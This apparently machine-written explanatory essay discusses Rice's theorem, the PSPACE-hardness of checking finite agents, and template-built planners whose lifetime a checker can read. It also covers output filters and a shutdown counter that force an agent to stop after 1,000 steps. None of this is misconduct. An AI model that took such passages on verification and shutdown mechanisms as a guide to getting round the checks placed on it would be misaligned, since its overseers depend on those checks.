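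They also think that checking a finite computer would take a much bigger one, which would need a bigger one still to check it. For this question, though, the checker needs only about twice the agent's memory, with n bits to simulate the agent and roughly another n to count its steps, so the main obstacle is time. Replying to the finite-memory argument, Gumbau Mezquita classifies the worst cases of such checks as PSPACE-hard, meaning they are at least as hard as every problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. Computer scientists expect that no fast method solves all of these problems, but they haven't proved it.

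### Agents with a readable lifetime

A designer doesn't have to accept arbitrary programs. Suppose a workshop builds all its planners from one template, so that they share a planning method and differ only in a single line, which sets either m to a whole number or γ to a fraction below 1. A checker can read from this line whether an agent has a last step and, if so, which one. Having a last step is a non-trivial property among the workshop's agents, but it is easy to decide.

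The template must require an actual number for m. If it allowed "m = s² + s, where s is the number of steps after which p stops", it would include the planner described above, and the question would be undecidable again. The checker must also return no verdict on programs that don't fit the template, even if they behave exactly like programs that do. But the template can still express every finite-lifetime AIμ policy, provided that the environment's program calculates its probabilities and rewards as exact fractions.

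For alignment, Melo and colleagues recommend starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it. This yields infinitely many systems with the property, without the need to analyse an arbitrary program. They also describe a filter that replaces any output the judge rejects with one it accepts.

A filter could also force an agent to start its holiday after 1,000 steps of work if it hasn't already. As long as the agent always acts, and works in the first step, the combined system would certainly act as a mortal agent in this environment. But we couldn't learn from the filter how far ahead the planner inside it looks. Similarly, a counter that shuts an agent down after step 1,000 makes the agent mortal without making it expect to die.

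### What the theorem leaves open about one program

The opening post in *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much* infers from the theorem that an agent can't reliably work out another agent's decision theory from its source code, or even its own. One reply gives the counterexample of a program consisting only of "return 0", which obviously halts. Another objects that the same reasoning would mean we can't establish any property of any program. The theorem itself doesn't imply that, but the objection succeeds against applying the theorem to individual programs.

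The post says that the problem remains even if the two agents are clones. But an agent can compare its program's text with its clone's, character by character. If the texts are identical, both programs compute the same function, and both contain the same lifetime if they contain one at all. The agent can therefore learn that its clone plans for the same length of time as it does, even if it can't work out how long that is.

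A particular method of proof may still be unable to settle how some individual agents will behave, but this follows from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, not Rice's theorem. Let p be a program that searches through every proof from the standard axioms of mathematics and stops if it finds a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, $A_p$ will work forever. But Gödel showed in 1931 that consistent axioms of this kind can't prove their own consistency, so they can't prove that $A_p$ will never take a holiday. Stronger axioms can prove it, and anyone who is confident that the standard axioms are consistent can be equally confident that $A_p$ will act as an immortal agent would.
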